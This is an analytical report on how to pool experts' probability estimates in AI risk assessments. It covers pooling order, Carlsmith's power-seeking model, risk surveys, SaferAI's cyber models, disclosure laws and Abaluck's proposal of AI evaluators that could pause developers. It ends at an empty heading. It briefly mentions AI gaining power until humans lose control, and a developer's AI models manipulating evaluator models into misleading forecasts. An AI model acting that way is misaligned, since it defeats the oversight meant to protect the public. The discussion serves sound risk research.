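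The studies that Knol and colleagues describe differed in how much they disclosed about who the experts were and what each one judged. The modified-crops team numbered the experts' judgments and listed the participants' names separately. The *Campylobacter* team also used numbers but promised before the interviews that no names would appear in the paper, so that experts would feel free to contradict their colleagues or their own earlier views. In a study of the health effects of ultrafine particles, all but one of the experts became co-authors, but the charts showed only how many experts had chosen each rating. Readers could look into the backgrounds of nearly everyone on the panel but could not match a person to a rating.

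Codes protect experts only if nothing else in the report identifies them. For *Estimating the number of people living with dementia at different stages*, a study of India, one researcher handled the emails while another analysed the answers without seeing any names. The team also edited comments that could identify someone, for example by changing "our previous research" to "previous research". Details listed beside each code need the same care. If a panel has only one member from industry, labelling each row "industry" or "university" identifies that person. The analyst can instead use broader categories, or have an independent reviewer check the conflicts of interest and publish a summary.

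The judgments could also be kept anonymous during the elicitation and the names revealed at the end, which *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* suggests as an option for reviewers of scientific papers. This prevents a senior member's reputation from swaying the others during the discussion. It does little to protect experts from their employers, because experts who know they will be named later have the same reasons to be careful from the start. Letting each expert decide afterwards whether to be named would avoid this problem, but the experts with the most to lose would probably stay anonymous.

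For most risk panels, the best default seems to be publishing coded answers with written reasons and a separate list of members. Readers can then redo the pooling and judge the panel's overall balance, though they can't hold a particular person to a particular figure. If the panel is very small or the subject is so contentious that specialists could match the codes to the names, the analyst may have to leave out the list of members or publish the answers unlinked. Before unlinking them, the analyst should calculate the results without each expert in turn, since readers won't be able to.

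## Should experts be pooled before or after the risk is calculated?

If every expert has estimated every step of a risk model, the analyst should usually calculate each expert's overall risk before pooling. AI risk models often multiply the probabilities of several steps, such as a system gaining a dangerous capability, someone misusing it and the safeguards failing. Pooling each step separately ignores which answers came from the same expert, and this can change the result severalfold even if the pooling rule stays the same.

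### Two experts and three steps

Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps. Expert 1 gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and Expert 2 gives each 10%. Expert 1's estimate of the overall risk is then 0.9 cubed, or 72.9%, and Expert 2's is 0.1 cubed, or 0.1%.

| | Pool each step, then multiply | Multiply, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 12.5% | 4.9% |

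Averaging the experts' probabilities makes each step 50%, and 50% cubed is 12.5%. There are eight ways to take each step's estimate from either Expert 1 or Expert 2, and the average of the eight overall risks is also 12.5%. Only two of these combinations match what an expert actually believes. The other six mix high estimates for some steps with low estimates for others, which gives overall risks of 8.1% or 0.9%. Pooling the steps first therefore ignores that Expert 1's estimates are high at every step.

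An analyst can pool step by step and still get 36.5%, but only by updating the weights after each step. If the first step happens, that is evidence for Expert 1, whose weight rises from 50% to 90%. The pooled chance of the second step is then 82%. If that happens too, Expert 1's weight rises to 98.8% and the pooled chance of the third step is 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives 36.5%.

The logarithmic pool changes for a different reason, which is rescaling. Without rescaling, the geometric mean would give 2.7% in either order. If the analyst pools at each step, the geometric mean is 30% for "happens" and 30% for "doesn't happen", and rescaling raises both to 50%. Multiplying the three rescaled probabilities gives 12.5%. If the analyst pools the final answers instead, the geometric means are 2.7% for a catastrophe and 52% for no catastrophe, and rescaling them once gives 4.9%.

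Pooling the steps first can also make the linear pool too high. Suppose Expert 1 gives the three steps 90%, 10% and 50%, and Expert 2 gives them 10%, 90% and 50%. Both put the overall risk at 4.5%, but each step still averages 50%, so the pooled risk is again 12.5%.

The gap grows with the number of steps. If one expert gives each of six steps a 90% probability and another gives each 10%, the linear pool of their final answers is 26.6%, while pooling each step first gives 1.6%.

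Pooling the estimates for each step first makes sense if the experts are specialists. A virologist may know a lot about one step and nothing about the next, so the analyst should take each step's estimate from the experts who understand it. Pooling first also makes sense if being right about one step is no evidence of being right about the others. But if learning that Expert 1 was wrong about the first step would make us trust Expert 1 less on the second, the analyst should keep each expert's answers together. Intermediate cases are also possible. If there is a 50% chance that one expert is right about every step, and a 50% chance that the experts are equally likely to be right about each step separately, the risk is 24.5%.

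### When does the order make no difference?

Morgan's rule is never to combine experts' distributions if they will be inputs to a non-linear model. The rule is a useful warning, but it is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

It is too strict for a linear pool with one uncertain input. Suppose each computer infected by a worm infects $x$ others, so the fifth round of infections reaches $x^5$ computers. Expert 1 says $x$ is 1 and Expert 2 says it is 3. The fifth round is then either 1 computer or 243, and the average is 122. If the analyst pools first, the pooled distribution gives $x$ an even chance of being 1 or 3, and running it through the model again gives an even chance of 1 or 243. This works for any model $g$, however non-linear, because a linear pool amounts to picking an expert at random and using that expert's distribution:

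$$P_{\text{lin}}\big(g(x)\le y\big)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i\big(g(x)\le y\big)$$

The order does matter if the analyst passes on only the pooled mean. The mean of $x$ is 2, so the calculation gives $2^5 = 32$, about a quarter of the correct average.

The formula also holds for several inputs if $x$ stands for all of them together and each expert supplies a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values. In the three-step example, linearly pooling the two joint distributions gives a 36.5% probability that all three steps happen, the same as pooling the final answers.

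In practice, analysts often pool the inputs one at a time. In the study of US steel flows, Dong and colleagues pooled the experts' judgments into a single distribution for each quantity because the next calculation needed one. They note that joint distributions are very hard to elicit directly, so analysts usually elicit the variables separately and combine them. Many of the study's inputs were the shares of steel going from one process to the next. The model multiplies these shares along the supply chain, so pooling them separately can lose the link between an expert's answers, as in the three-step example.

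If a model only multiplies the probabilities of steps to get the chance that they all happen, each expert needs to give just one probability per step, assuming the earlier steps have happened. For ten yes-or-no steps, that means ten probabilities, whereas a full joint distribution requires 1,023.

Morgan's rule is not strict enough for models that simply add their inputs. Suppose one expert expects two kinds of loss to cost $10 million each and another expects $20 million each, so their totals are $20 million and $40 million. If the analyst pools each kind of loss separately, with equal weights, and treats the two as independent, the average total is still $30 million, but there is a 50% chance of a $30 million total, which neither expert expects. Compared with pooling the experts' totals, the standard deviation falls from $10 million to $7.1 million, and the chance of a $40 million total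 falls from 50% to 25%.

Even with complete joint distributions, the order can matter for the logarithmic pool when several inputs lead to the same output. It makes no difference if the model turns each input value into a different output value, as the worm model does. The three steps can turn out in eight ways, seven of which mean no catastrophe. Pooling over all eight gives a 12.5% probability of catastrophe, but merging the seven before pooling gives 4.9%. The logarithmic pool's result again depends on how the outcomes are divided, here because the experts disagree about how many steps would fail.

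Cooney and White (2023), in *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, explain why analysts may still want to pool first. A model of a treatment's cost-effectiveness has many other uncertain parts, and the analyst has to choose a suitable survival curve. Doing this separately for every expert takes a lot of work and gives the decision-maker many more scenarios to compare. This objection to separate calculations is weaker when a simulation runs automatically, because an analyst who planned 10,000 runs can divide them among the experts with almost no extra work.

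### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI multiplies the probabilities of six steps:

- By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically.
- There are strong incentives to build them.
- Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways.
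- This grows until humanity permanently loses control.
- The loss of control is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith first estimated the risk at about 5% and later revised it to about 10%. Ten reviewers of the report each gave their own probability for every step, so a reader can multiply each reviewer's estimates before pooling the results.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay also posted under the name Froolow, Bates adapted Carlsmith's steps for a survey of 42 readers of online forums interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. The survey asked about a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI, without the 2070 deadline. Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. For each step, a computer picked one person's answer at random. It then multiplied the answers together, and repeated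 the whole process 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the odds across these artificial forecasts gave a risk of 1.6%, and about half of the forecasts were below 3%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where this risk is low.

The table combines figures from the essay with others that Bates calculated in reply to readers.

| How the survey answers were combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
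|---|---|---|
| Pool each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Mix different people's answers, multiply, then pool | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then pool | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The arithmetic means in the first two rows are almost equal because mixing people's answers at random is another way of pooling the steps first. Keeping each person's answers together raises the mean from 9.7% to 17.3%, which suggests that some respondents gave consistently high or consistently low answers on several steps.

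Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from applying the geometric mean of odds to the final answers instead of to each step. That change alone gives 2.3%, and mixing the answers accounts for only the further drop to 1.6%. Pooling the same 5,000 artificial forecasts with the arithmetic mean gives a risk of nearly 10%. Bates instead attributed the fall to uncertainty that earlier models had ignored.

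### The criticism of Bates's method

One commenter objected to breaking up each person's answers, because people who disagree about AI risk tend to have different models of the world rather than unrelated opinions. Bates called this the strongest argument against the method and agreed that correlated answers were its main weakness. Bates found more correlation in the survey than chance would produce, but thought the conclusion would still hold, and most of the correlation involved the question about how difficult alignment is.

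Mixing also gives a person with extreme views too much influence on how many forecasts come out low. If one of 11 people gives tiny probabilities to three steps, one or more of those probabilities appear in 9% of the real forecasts but 25% of the artificial ones. When Bates left out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric result rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Another objection concerned what the artificial forecasts mean. Bates treated them as possible worlds, and 7.6% of them had a risk above 35%. If there is a 7.6% chance of living in such a world, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7% to the overall risk, which is already more than 1.6%. On Bates's interpretation, the overall probability is therefore the arithmetic mean. Bates replied that the spread matters more than any single figure, because low-risk and high-risk worlds call for different policies.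 This is a good reason to publish the spread, but a forecast that combines one person's optimism with another's pessimism may describe a world that no one considers plausible.

Several commenters also thought the six-step structure itself lowered the estimate. Respondents may give a later step too low a probability if they forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened. Some researchers think a catastrophe is likely unless several protections all work. In such a model, pooling the steps first can raise the estimated risk instead of lowering it. Suppose Expert 1 gives each of three necessary protections a 10% chance of working and Expert 2 gives each 90%. Their overall risks are 99.9% and 27.1%, which average 63.5%. Averaging their estimates for each protection first gives each a 50% chance of working, and an overall risk of 87.5%.

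### SaferAI's cyberattack models

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, pooled its experts after calculating the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of how AI could increase the damage from attacks such as phishing and ransomware. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

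For one model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated these quantities at several levels of AI capability, then discussed their estimates and revised them. Each run of the simulation picked one expert at random and drew every quantity from that expert's distributions. The result is an equal-weight linear pool of the risks calculated from each expert's estimates. Murray and colleagues chose this method because an expert's estimates may be correlated with one another.

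Their main text does not report what pooling each quantity first would have given, but a simple case shows how much the order could matter. If one expert thinks AI doubles all four quantities and another thinks it changes none of them, the expected damage rises 16-fold according to the first and not at all according to the second. Averaging these two results gives an 8.5-fold increase, while averaging each quantity first gives 1.5 to the fourth power, or about 5-fold.

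Picking one expert at a time does not preserve every link between quantities, because each expert may be unsure about something that affects several of them, such as the attackers' skill. If a high value for one quantity makes a high value for another more likely, drawing the two independently understates the average and the upper tail of the calculated risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that some simpler cyber risk models treat such variables as independent or only weakly correlated. In its models, SaferAI reduces this problem for the steps of an attack by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded.

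For the other eight models, SaferAI replaced the human panel with five simulated experts. It gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 a description of each cybersecurity specialist and had it answer in that role. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values. How SaferAI pooled the estimates is less clear. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes taking a simple average of the simulated experts' estimates, which would mean pooling before the calculation, but later describes drawing all the quantities from one expert at a time. The two methods would give different totals if one simulated expert gave high estimates throughout.

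SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model, where it could compare them with the human panel. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of numbers and damage were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. In some cases, the two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

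The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. This makes the order of pooling matter less, but it may only mean that five roles played by the same language model are too similar to represent the range of human opinion. Murray and colleagues consider the method experimental and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

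## How do AI risk surveys combine and show their experts?

The main surveys of AI risk report either the mean of their experts' probabilities, which is an equal-weight linear pool, or the median. None uses the logarithmic pool for its headline figure or gives more weight to experts with better forecasting records. These choices can change the headline figure severalfold, because experts' answers about AI catastrophe often differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and some answer zero.

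### Five surveys and their rules

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, a mix of experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.1%. For human extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Reporting the groups separately shows how far apart they are. If we weight the two catastrophe medians equally, the linear pool is about 7% and the logarithmic pool about 5%, so the choice of pooling rule matters little when combining the two medians. It could matter much more within each group, but the medians don't show how much individual estimates vary.

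In 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers, mainly about when machines will match human workers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the survey's analysts fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and then combined the curves in a linear pool by averaging their probabilities for each year.

Three newer projects ask experts about harm more directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI also asked biologists and biosecurity specialists about epidemics and reported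 the results in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

| Survey | Who answered | Rule for the headline | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 80 experts, 89 superforecasters | Median of each group | AI catastrophe by 2100: 12% (AI experts), 2.1% (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Thousands of AI researchers | Mean of fitted curves | 50% chance by 2047 that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people |
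| FRI biological risk study | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | Median of each group | Human-caused epidemic: 0.3% a year, or 1.5% with certain AI capabilities |
| Delphi study, 2025 | 272 experts | Mean | 18 of 24 AI risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years |
| FRI monthly panel, 2026 | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Median, with means for some questions | AI catastrophe by 2100: 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

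### The Delphi study's means

Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a harm that is harder to measure, such as a global collapse of democracy. Experts rated only the risks in their own areas, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

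The highest figure was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. The experts' mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe from this source was 21.5% if governments and companies take no new precautions, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval shows how precisely the survey measured the mean, not the range of expert opinion. It would shrink if more experts took part, even if they disagreed just as much.

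The interval's width allows a rough estimate of how much the experts disagreed. For the 120 who claimed expertise in this area, it implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the mean. Since no answer can be below zero, many experts must have given low figures while a minority gave very high ones. If the answers follow a beta distribution, a common shape for values between 0 and 1, the three aggregates are roughly as follows.

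| Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Linear pool (published) | 21.5% |
| Median (estimated) | 9% |
| Logarithmic pool (estimated) | 4% |

The last two rows depend on the assumed shape, and a single answer of exactly 0% would reduce the logarithmic pool to zero. But the large gap between the mean and the typical answer is probably real. Saeri and colleagues note that experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

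The same skew affects another of the study's main findings, that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies take practical, affordable precautions. The mean would be 5% if one expert in ten said 50% and the other nine said zero, so a mean of 5% does not show that most experts see a substantial risk.

The way the survey asked for probabilities may also have raised the figures. An expert who divides 100 points in whole numbers cannot express a risk of 1 in 10,000 and has to write 0 or 1. In a survey that FRI published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they gave it as "1 in X". This 750,000-fold difference is far larger than any produced by the choice of pooling rule in these surveys.

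The Delphi study names many of its experts among the paper's nearly 200 authors and others in the acknowledgements, but it quotes their comments anonymously. Its charts show the average distribution for each risk rather than each expert's own. Saeri and colleagues state that all their data are public in an online repository, which should let readers replace the estimates above with exact ones.

### Medians and means in FRI's monthly panel

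By November 2025, FRI's panel had 339 experts: computer scientists, AI company employees, economists and policy specialists. It also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. For most questions, Murphy and colleagues report the median answer of each group. Reweighting the experts to match the wider population from which they were invited did not change the main conclusions.

For questions with several possible outcomes, they report means instead, because medians don't always add up to 100%. Suppose three experts each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the others. The median for every scenario is then 10%, so the three medians total only 30%. The mean for each scenario is about 33%.

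Murphy and colleagues also combine the experts' whole distributions into a linear pool when they want to show total uncertainty. The median expert predicts that generative AI will assist 18% of US work hours in 2030. The table shows three ranges that could each be described as "the middle half of expert opinion".

| What the range describes | Range |
|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' medians | 9–30% |
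| Median of the experts' 25th percentiles to median of their 75th percentiles | 9–28% |
| Middle half of the linear pool | 7.3–34.6% |

The first range leaves out each expert's own uncertainty, and the second leaves out most of the disagreement between experts. The linear pool includes both, so it is the widest. Across all the questions where experts could express their uncertainty, disagreement between them accounts for 51% of the total variation. Murphy and colleagues cite Ranjan and Gneiting's finding that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated, and they present the pool as a description of the panel's views rather than its best forecast.

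The quartiles show disagreement that the median alone would hide. The experts' median probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

The panel considered catastrophic risks from AI in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period.

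| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To combine these into one overall risk, we would need the probability of each scenario. In 2025 the panel's mean for rapid progress by 2030 was 23%, but the question asked which scenario panelists would say in 2030 best matched the world. After readers objected to FRI's description of the result, FRI reworded it as the share of panelists expected to choose that scenario. That share is not quite the probability of rapid progress, because if panelists split their votes over an ambiguous world, it can be 23% even though nobody thinks rapid progress has clearly happened.

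Comparing medians can also mislead. Suppose three experts put a risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% under slow progress. Under rapid progress, the first expert raises the estimate to 0.5% and the other two change nothing. The median rises from 0.3% to 0.5%, although most of the panel sees no effect. When FRI estimated AI's share of all catastrophic risk, it avoided this problem by calculating the share for each respondent before taking the median. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

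### What does a median of 0.3% represent?

The biological risk study asked how likely people were to cause, accidentally or deliberately, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the 1.5% estimate had therefore become the relevant one within months of the survey.

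People do not always revise their estimates as their answers to hypothetical questions suggest. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, later asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question, which also counted outbreaks causing at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%. This is a reason to be careful about treating the conditional forecast of 1.5% as what experts would say once the condition holds, though it does not show that anyone was inconsistent, because the two panels had different members.

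Parry and colleagues also report quartiles of 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold difference. These figures are enough to show that the mean is at least 0.33%, but not to calculate either pool. An invented panel of nine with the same median and quartiles can illustrate what the pools might be. Its answers are 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%.

| Rule | Nine answers as given | Two highest lowered to 1.5% and 2% | Lowest changed to 0% |
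|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0% |

Every column has the same published median and quartiles. A reader also needs to know how high the top quarter of the answers go to estimate the linear pool, and how low the bottom quarter go to estimate the logarithmic pool.

The study also gives a rough indication of how performance weights might change the result. The forecasters had predicted the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI. Among the 15 who predicted those results best, the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.18% instead of 0.3%. The difference is small compared with the spread of the answers, and skill at predicting one trial may not carry over to predicting epidemics.

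After learning the trial's results and seeing one another's forecasts, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%, and the answers moved closer together, which would also make the results of the pooling rules more similar. It is not clear how much of the convergence came from the trial's results and how much from seeing other people's forecasts.

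### What to do with answers of 0%

Exact zeros were common in the AI Impacts survey. Adamczewski reports one group of researchers' estimates of the chance that machines would, within a given time, be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Full automation within | Mean (linear pool) | Median | 15th percentile | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
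| 20 years | 12.3% | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| 50 years | 24.7% | 10% | 0% | 60% |

At least half the respondents answered zero to the 10-year question, so the logarithmic pool of the unaltered answers is zero, or undefined if anyone answered 100%. Some respondents did answer 100% to the survey's timing questions.

An analyst can replace the zeros with a small number, but with so many zeros, the choice of number largely determines the logarithmic pool. In an invented panel of 20 that roughly matches the 10-year row, 11 people say 0%, six say 5% and three say 30%. The linear pool is 6.0% and the median is 0%. The logarithmic pool is 2.8% if each zero is changed to 1%, 0.8% if it is changed to 0.1%, and 0.02% if it is changed to one in a million. Respondents who answered 0% may have meant "impossible", "below half a percent" or just "no".

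Adamczewski tried a related method on the real data, limiting how extreme answers could be before taking the geometric mean of odds. Raising answers below 10% to 10% and lowering those above 90% to 90% gave roughly the same result as the linear pool. Adamczewski considers these limits extreme, since some survey questions explicitly asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10% and a 90% chance. Adamczewski rejects the method for a headline figure because the result depends so heavily on the cut-off.

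Averaging dates instead of probabilities does not help. Another group of respondents estimated how many years it would take for full automation to become 50% likely. Their median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers pushed the mean to about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski eventually chose the median, with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. The median's main appeal is that it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Compared with the mean, it gives lower probabilities for early dates and higher ones for late dates, so the combined forecast looks more certain.

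| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, tasks and occupations together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The change from 2047 to 2073 is only partly an effect of the median, because Adamczewski also merged the questions about tasks and occupations. Still, at 26 years, it is larger than the change between surveys that commentators often discuss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "sharp shift" in researchers' median date from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in the 2023 survey, a difference of 14 years.

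Adamczewski also recommends, with much more confidence, showing the range of responses. The original charts showed a confidence interval for the mean, as the Delphi study does, and a random selection of individual curves. Adamczewski's chart instead shades the middle half of the respondents' curves, which runs from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. Adamczewski released the survey answers with the code, so readers can apply a different pooling rule.

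### Why the surveys' headlines are so far apart

The Delphi panel's mean estimate for dangerous capabilities by 2030 is 21.5%, while the FRI panel's median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 1%, even if progress is rapid. The pooling rule probably explains only a small part of this gap. On the estimate above, the Delphi panel's median would be about 9%.

The definition of a catastrophe matters more. For FRI, an event must kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, whereas a loss of $100 billion is enough in the Delphi study. FRI also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. The product, about 16%, is close to the Delphi figures. The comparison is loose because it multiplies two medians and because 50 deaths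 is a much lower threshold than the Delphi study's one million, but it suggests that the two panels may disagree less than their headline figures imply.

The choice of experts probably matters as well. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, and that each expert rated only the risks in their own specialty. A different pooling rule would not correct either bias.

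### From developers' tests to probabilities

AI developers publish the results of safety tests in documents called system cards. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI handled biological risk in the cards for the 2025 models Claude 4 and GPT-5. Each company assessed whether its model had crossed a capability threshold. A model reaches the lower threshold when it can substantially help novices make dangerous weapons, and the higher one when it can help experts develop new kinds of threat.

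A threshold finding concerns what a model can do, so it does not by itself give the probability of a catastrophe. FRI's biological risk study offers one way to link the two, because its experts estimated the risk if AI reached particular test results, and how safeguards would change it. Their median estimate was 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also acted to stop users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

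A yes-or-no finding about a threshold can conceal disagreement just as a median does. Suppose three of five assessors are sure that a model has not crossed a threshold and two are sure that it has. A majority vote gives "not crossed", and the median probability that it has crossed is zero. The linear pool is 40%, and the logarithmic pool is undefined.

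## Which choices must an AI risk report disclose?

An AI risk report should disclose every choice that could move its risk estimate across a decision threshold. For most panels, that means at least the pooling rule, the weights and any experts left out. None of the main AI laws and codes in Europe and the United States appears to require this, and companies can comply with them without giving a numerical probability.

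### What the rules require now

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. But they can give these estimates in words, such as a score of "moderate", or "unlikely" for probability combined with "high" for impact. The Code lists expert panels as one possible source of information, but none of its measures covers how to combine the experts' answers. Even so, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the Code's approach to risk modelling and estimation a major advance over current practice. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has confirmed that companies can use the Code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

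Signatories must send the EU's AI Office their risk estimates with a justification, and keep a record of key decisions in case the Office asks for it. The choice of pooling rule is arguably a key decision, so the Office could probably find out which rule a company used, but the public gets only a summary.

The Code does mention combining forecasts in one place. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached, and they may use aggregate forecasts made with other companies. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a taskforce of signatories has discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry view. That view would also depend on the pooling rule. If three companies put the chance of reaching a new tier within a year at 80%, 5% and 5%, the linear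 pool is 30%, the logarithmic pool is 18% and the median is 5%.

California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law doesn't say how probable a risk must be to count as material, and it doesn't require developers to report a probability.

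SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and the developer made them in good faith. A developer that calculated a linear pool of 2.4% and a logarithmic pool of 0.4%, then published only the lower figure, might violate this ban. The developer could argue that logarithmic pooling is a respectable method, but it isn't clear whether that defense would succeed.

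New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a core template, so the New York law probably doesn't require probabilities either. The synopsis in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists safety frameworks, summaries of risk assessments and incident reports, but doesn't mention probabilities or pooling.

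Illinois adds a useful requirement, a yearly independent audit. According to the law firm Akerman, auditors will check whether developers follow their own stated protocols. If a developer wrote its pooling rule into its published safety framework, an outsider would therefore check that it used that rule. California also requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. A developer could commit itself to a pooling rule in this way without any new law.

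### Proposals that would make the numbers binding

The pooling rule matters much more if a probability triggers a legal consequence. The EU Code already allows companies to include risk estimates in the criteria they use to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasting models, called evaluators, with read-only access to each developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would independently forecast the probability of specific disasters over the next one to 12 months. If the forecasts rose too high, the developer would have to pause until they had fallen for a fixed period.

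Abaluck leaves most thresholds for later work, but considers a risk of extinction above 10% within a year clearly high enough for immediate action. A rule fixed in advance would combine the different risks into one headline figure, perhaps the highest of them. The proposal doesn't say how to combine several evaluators' forecasts of the same risk. Suppose five evaluators put the risk of extinction within a year at 40%, 5%, 5%, 1% and 1%. The linear pool is 10.4%, which would trigger action. The logarithmic pool is 4.3% and the median is 5%, neither of which would trigger it.

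The order of the calculation also affects the headline figure. Suppose one evaluator gives a biological disaster a 12% probability and a cyber disaster 2%, and another gives the reverse. The headline figure is 7% if the agency averages the forecasts for each risk and then takes the highest average, but 12% if it takes each evaluator's highest forecast and then averages those.

Abaluck worries that a developer's AI models might persuade an evaluator to give misleading forecasts, and suggests using evaluators from different sources to make this harder. The pooling rule affects how much damage one corrupted evaluator could do. If all five evaluators say 20% and one switches to one in a billion, the linear pool falls only to 16% and the median stays at 20%, but the logarithmic pool falls to 0.5%. In the other direction, a single evaluator that stays above 50% keeps the linear pool above 10% and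 could prolong a pause indefinitely. The median resists both kinds of manipulation, so it is a reasonable choice for an automatic trigger even if another rule would give a better estimate.

### A test for what to disclose

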